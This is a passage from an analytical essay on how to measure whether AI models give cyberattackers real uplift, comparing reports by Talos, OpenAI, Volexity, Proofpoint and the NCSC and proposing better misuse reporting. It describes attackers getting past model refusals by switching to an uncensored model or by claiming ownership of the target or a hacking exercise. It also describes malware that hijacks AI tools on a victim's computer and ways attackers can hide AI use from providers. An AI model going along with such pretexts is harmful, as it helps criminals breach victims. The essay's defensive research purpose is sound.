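One case from Cisco Talos, the security research team of the networking company Cisco, does include some of the operator's history. In 2026, the operator of a bulk-mail business had an AI model build and run a system that tested millions of old email addresses. Public complaints from 2009 to 2011 describe the same operator's earlier site, which collected users' address books and sent their contacts invitations that appeared to come from friends. So the operator already knew how to run mass mailings, and AI supplied the software engineering. This distinction is helpful, but a 15-year gap is too long for a proper comparison, and nobody knows what a hired programmer would have achieved.

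### When a model appears or disappears

The release of a new model could be a natural experiment, which is an event outside the researchers' control that changes one thing for some people and not for others. Attackers' skills barely change in a few weeks, so a sudden change in their results would more likely come from the model.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 looks like a promising test because the attackers didn't choose the date. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on June 12, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models returned on July 1. If skilled attackers depended on these models, their results should have fallen for 19 days and then recovered.

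Published cases would show hardly any of that. In July, CPO Magazine reported that Anthropic's Mythos was still in private testing and that Fable, which is more restricted, had become widely available only in recent weeks. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved either model, so there was no known misuse to interrupt. Attackers could also have switched to another model.

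Even if Anthropic had been finding occasional serious misuse of these models, 19 days without them would have been too short to tell the two explanations apart. At one case a month, the company would expect about 0.6 cases in 19 days, and would find none 53% of the time even if the models had stayed available. It would need to be finding about five cases a month for a 19-day gap to be surprising.

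Anthropic could use its own logs to check whether users it later banned completed less of their work while the stronger model was unavailable, and whether the drop was larger for skilled users than for beginners. That comparison wouldn't depend on the number of published cases. But if the model's safeguards had already been blocking these users' requests, taking the model away would change little.

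Changes in safeguards may be more useful than withdrawals. A company introducing a stricter filter could do so in stages, choosing at random which accounts get it first. No account would have weaker safeguards than before, and the company could measure how much the filter hindered skilled and unskilled users.

Talos found a small natural experiment of this kind. A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find flaws in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. One model refused, so the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users. The attacker's skill had not changed, so refusals were probably the main obstacle, though the two models may also have differed in ability.

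This attacker seems to have been unusual. Talos found that most of the other attackers got past refusals with simple claims, such as that they owned the system or were taking part in a hacking exercise. Safeguards are therefore a poor explanation for those attackers' modest results.

### What attackers leave on their machines

Programs such as Claude Code save records of a user's prompts on the user's own computer. Talos collected a large number of these files from several AI tools, along with some of the attackers' scripts and logs. Such records can include failures, and uses of models that their developers don't monitor.

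Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. One person who apparently couldn't program got a model to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to run it on. The tool worked, but the person had to argue with the model to get each repair. At the other extreme, Talos describes a system called Hephaestus, which divided attacks among more than a dozen specialized agents and could run them unattended. Its operators broke into a series of organizations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

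Users' prompts provide some of the best evidence for the weak-actor explanation because they show what a person doesn't understand. A Brazilian operator whose model ran more than 500 commands kept asking how to run the code the model had written. Someone who saw only the commands might have thought the operator was an expert. This evidence conflicts with Anthropic's claim that technical skill no longer separates dangerous attackers from others.

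Still, Talos doesn't say how many attackers it studied, and it chose cases to show the range of what it found. It assesses four operators' skills in most detail and rates none of them above intermediate as a software developer, so the claim about advanced users rests on fewer details than the claim about novices. Talos also didn't compare anyone's results with and without AI, and skilled people would have achieved more than novices even without it.

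Finding AI on an attacker's server doesn't prove that it contributed to the attack. In one case, a Turkish-speaking operator secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 machines connected at once. There were many AI sessions across the operator's servers, but the conversations Talos recovered were about other work, such as repairing a login system, so counting this as an AI-assisted attack would be a guess.

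Leaked criminal chats can provide the missing baseline. The internal messages of Conti, a large ransomware gang, leaked in early 2022 and show how a skilled crew divided up its work before ChatGPT existed. Messages from a similar crew in 2026 would show which jobs AI had taken over and what the members thought of the results. Devices that police seize may also reveal AI users whom no AI company would have noticed, because police usually choose suspects for reasons other than their use of AI.

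### One group seen from three sides

OpenAI and the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint have all described the Chinese-speaking phishing group from OpenAI's October 2025 report. Volexity calls it UTA0388, and Proofpoint calls it UNK_DropPitch. OpenAI connected the group's accounts to both names.

| | OpenAI | Volexity | Proofpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saw | Prompts and answers | Phishing emails and five versions of the malware | Phishing emails, early malware and the operators' commands |
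| Evidence of AI | Direct | Invented details and incoherent text | None mentioned |
| What it couldn't see | What happened after the text or code left ChatGPT | The prompts | The prompts |

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes operators who worded their emails carefully, but Volexity saw much sloppier work. According to The Hacker News (2025), Volexity concluded with medium confidence that the group had used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to write and send some emails with little or no human oversight.

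Both could be right, since the group may have edited some emails in ChatGPT and produced others in bulk with another tool. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the operators ever automated their phishing. Volexity's evidence makes it more likely that they did, though it doesn't identify the model. Volexity also saw emails in French and German, while OpenAI names only English, Chinese and Japanese. So OpenAI may well have seen only part of the group's AI use, and its verdict of "incremental efficiency" covers only what it saw.

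Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* describes the victims' side of the attacks in the spring of 2025. The group pretended to be an investment firm and wrote to analysts who followed Taiwan's chip industry. One of the group's programs wrongly treated its own server's greeting as a command. Typing errors suggested that the operators were entering commands by hand. If a target interested them, they installed a commercial remote-management program.

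These mistakes support OpenAI's description of the group as competent but unsophisticated. But the summary of Volexity's findings in Malpedia, a public catalog of malware, describes a "sophisticated blend" of phishing and automation. A researcher comparing skilled and unskilled attackers could therefore put this group in either category, depending on which description they used.

The case comes close to a before-and-after study. The malware went through five versions between April and September 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* says it progressed from basic tools to ones with encrypted connections. The ChatGPT users had asked for help with such connections, and OpenAI noticed that their code resembled the malware. If OpenAI had published the dates of those requests, researchers could check whether new features appeared soon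 afterwards.

Even then, they would have no good baseline. Nobody has said when the group began using AI, so the clumsy program Proofpoint found may have been partly written by a model. Proofpoint had also given the group a temporary name because it hadn't watched them for long. None of the three companies reported how many victims the group compromised, or how many it would have compromised without AI.

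### Why careful attackers may still leave no trace

Volexity recognized AI by its mistakes. A group that had checked its emails properly might have sent equally AI-written text without anyone suspecting it.

Attackers can also hide the whole process. Someone can ask a downloaded model for advice on a computer that never touches the victim's network, then write the code by hand. In May 2025, the NCSC said only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own AI models for attacks, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. No AI company would see those models in use, and the results of the people running them matter most to the weak-actor explanation.

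The AI company would sometimes misidentify who is making the requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware called QUIETVAULT that uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets. The requests would presumably look to the company behind those tools as if they came from the victim.

Evidence from victims therefore has a selection bias too, but it is useful because its bias differs from that of the AI companies' data. Suppose security firms find 50 groups using a company's model, and the company had independently caught 10 of them. The company's detection rate would be about 10/50, or 20%. If it caught 40 groups in all, the total number of groups would be about 40/0.20, or 200. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

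The method assumes that a group caught by the company is no more likely than any other to be found by the security firms. In practice, careless groups are easier for everyone to find, and companies share leads. Both make the estimated detection rate too high and the estimated number of unseen groups too low. Researchers could check the estimate with planted test accounts, and should make separate estimates for skilled and unskilled groups.

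### What did the attack counts of autumn 2026 show?

National counts of attacks avoid some of these problems, because a victim can report a break-in without knowing whether the attacker used AI. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24 by Britain's NCSC, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new kinds of weakness.

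The attackers were using ready-made systems for running AI agents, built for authorized security testing. They ran these systems with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-backed groups were using the most prominent system, Artex.

Growing skill among attackers can't easily explain a rise within about two months. The speed suggests that better or cheaper tools caused it, which fits the weak-AI explanation. But the models may have been capable enough earlier, and the ready-made systems may have supplied the engineering skill that most attackers lacked, which fits the weak-actor explanation. As with RAND's retest, running older models in the new systems would help to tell the two explanations apart.

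Martin also reports that these systems are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so the count may overrepresent attacks that use them.

The increase in Japan looks even larger. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That rate would produce about 1,600 reports in a month, more than eight times the spring level. The increase is far too large to be chance, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. But this is a count of breaches, not attackers, and one attacker with an exploit for a popular product can cause hundreds of breaches.

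A total can't show whose attacks increased. Suppose the number of reported attacks doubles from 100 to 200. Ten experienced gangs might have gone from ten attacks each to 20. A hundred beginners might have added one attack each. Or there might have been 400 attacks in both periods, of which victims noticed a quarter at first and half later. These possibilities have very different implications for uplift.

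The number of newly discovered software flaws is a poor measure of what attackers gained from AI, because defenders also use AI to find flaws. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported a surge in discoveries, with more than 1,000 flaws fixed in the Linux kernel alone in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

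NCSC predicted part of this in January 2024, when it thought AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. Both explanations are compatible with that prediction, so its success doesn't favor either.

To learn more from the totals, investigators would have to identify the attacker and the model in at least a random sample of incidents. They could then compare the increase among established groups with the increase among newcomers.

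### Estimating risk for each type of attacker

When the data leave out an important group, analysts can at least give that group its own line in the calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built separate models for nine kinds of attack. They rated attackers from OC1, amateurs, to OC5, the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. Each model multiplies four quantities:

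expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimated each quantity with and without AI. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs without AI | 1,000 | 20 | 1% | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Amateurs with AI | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | $5,000 | $4.5 million |
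| Skilled groups without AI | 10 | 10 | 20% | $1 million | $20 million |
| Skilled groups with AI | 10 | 10 to 40 | 20% to 30% | $1 million | $20 million to $120 million |

An analyst who studied only detected amateurs would find that AI had added $3.5 million in damage. If the skilled groups are included, the added damage could be anywhere from $3.5 million to $103.5 million. All of that uncertainty comes from ten groups that rarely appear in the data. The example doesn't show what those groups are doing, but it does show why learning about them would be more useful than studying another thousand amateurs.

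In seven of their nine models, Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of 2025 increased the risk. They found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weaker or stronger attackers more. At first glance, that counts against the weak-actor explanation.

It is weak evidence, though, because each model pairs a type of attacker with a type of attack. Amateurs send phishing emails, for instance, while top state teams spy with malware that keeps changing its form. A difference between the two could come from the attackers or the task. The comparison would be fairer if attackers at several levels attempted the same attack, though that isn't always realistic. Murray and colleagues also chose only attacks where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the seven out of nine is weak evidence about attacks in general.

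The numbers are also judgments. Nine human experts made estimates for one ransomware model, and a language model simulating five experts made them for the rest. Where both made estimates, the humans predicted much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

They also assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, without refusals. The results are therefore estimates of what AI could add, while misuse reports describe what people got from products with safeguards.

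### What should misuse reports publish?

AI companies could make their reports much more informative without naming anyone or describing how an attack works. For each case, they could publish:

- The attacker's skill before using AI, with the evidence for it, or "unknown" if there is none.
- How many harmful tasks the attacker tried, how many requests the model refused, and how often rephrasing got past a refusal.
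- Whether the model completed the task, and whether the attack then worked against a victim.

They should also explain how they found the accounts and chose the cases, and give totals for all the hacking accounts they investigated, by skill and result.

Suppose a company reports that it investigated 500 accounts. Earlier records show that 20 belonged to skilled attackers, six of whom broke into a real network. Among the other 480, five did. The company describes three of the break-ins in detail and says it chose them because they were unusual, so readers would know they weren't typical. Readers would also know that 30% of the skilled attackers succeeded, compared with about 1% of the rest. They still couldn't calculate uplift, because skilled attackers succeed more often without AI too. To calculate it, they would need to know how often the same 20 had succeeded before using AI.

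Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Details of how they catch misuse would help attackers avoid detection, and a company that looks harder for misuse may seem to have a worse problem than one that doesn't look. Companies could give exact figures to a trusted outside body and publish them later as ranges. Common definitions would also help, so that "successful attack" doesn't mean working code at one company and something else at another.

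After their hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND recommended that AI companies and security researchers build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. They also wanted governments to require AI developers to report the potential uplift from their models. The database could combine an AI company's record of when a group started using a model with a security firm's record of what the group had done before then.

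Such a database would have to link reports from different companies that describe the same people. Otherwise, UTA0388, UNK_DropPitch and OpenAI's banned accounts could count as three groups. Some public reports already contain enough detail to make these links. OpenAI used Anthropic's published details of a propaganda operation exposed in 2025 to connect it to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

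The database should also include failed attacks and attacks with no sign of AI, even though some of those attackers will have hidden their use of it. If the database contained only AI-assisted attacks, researchers would have nothing to compare them with.
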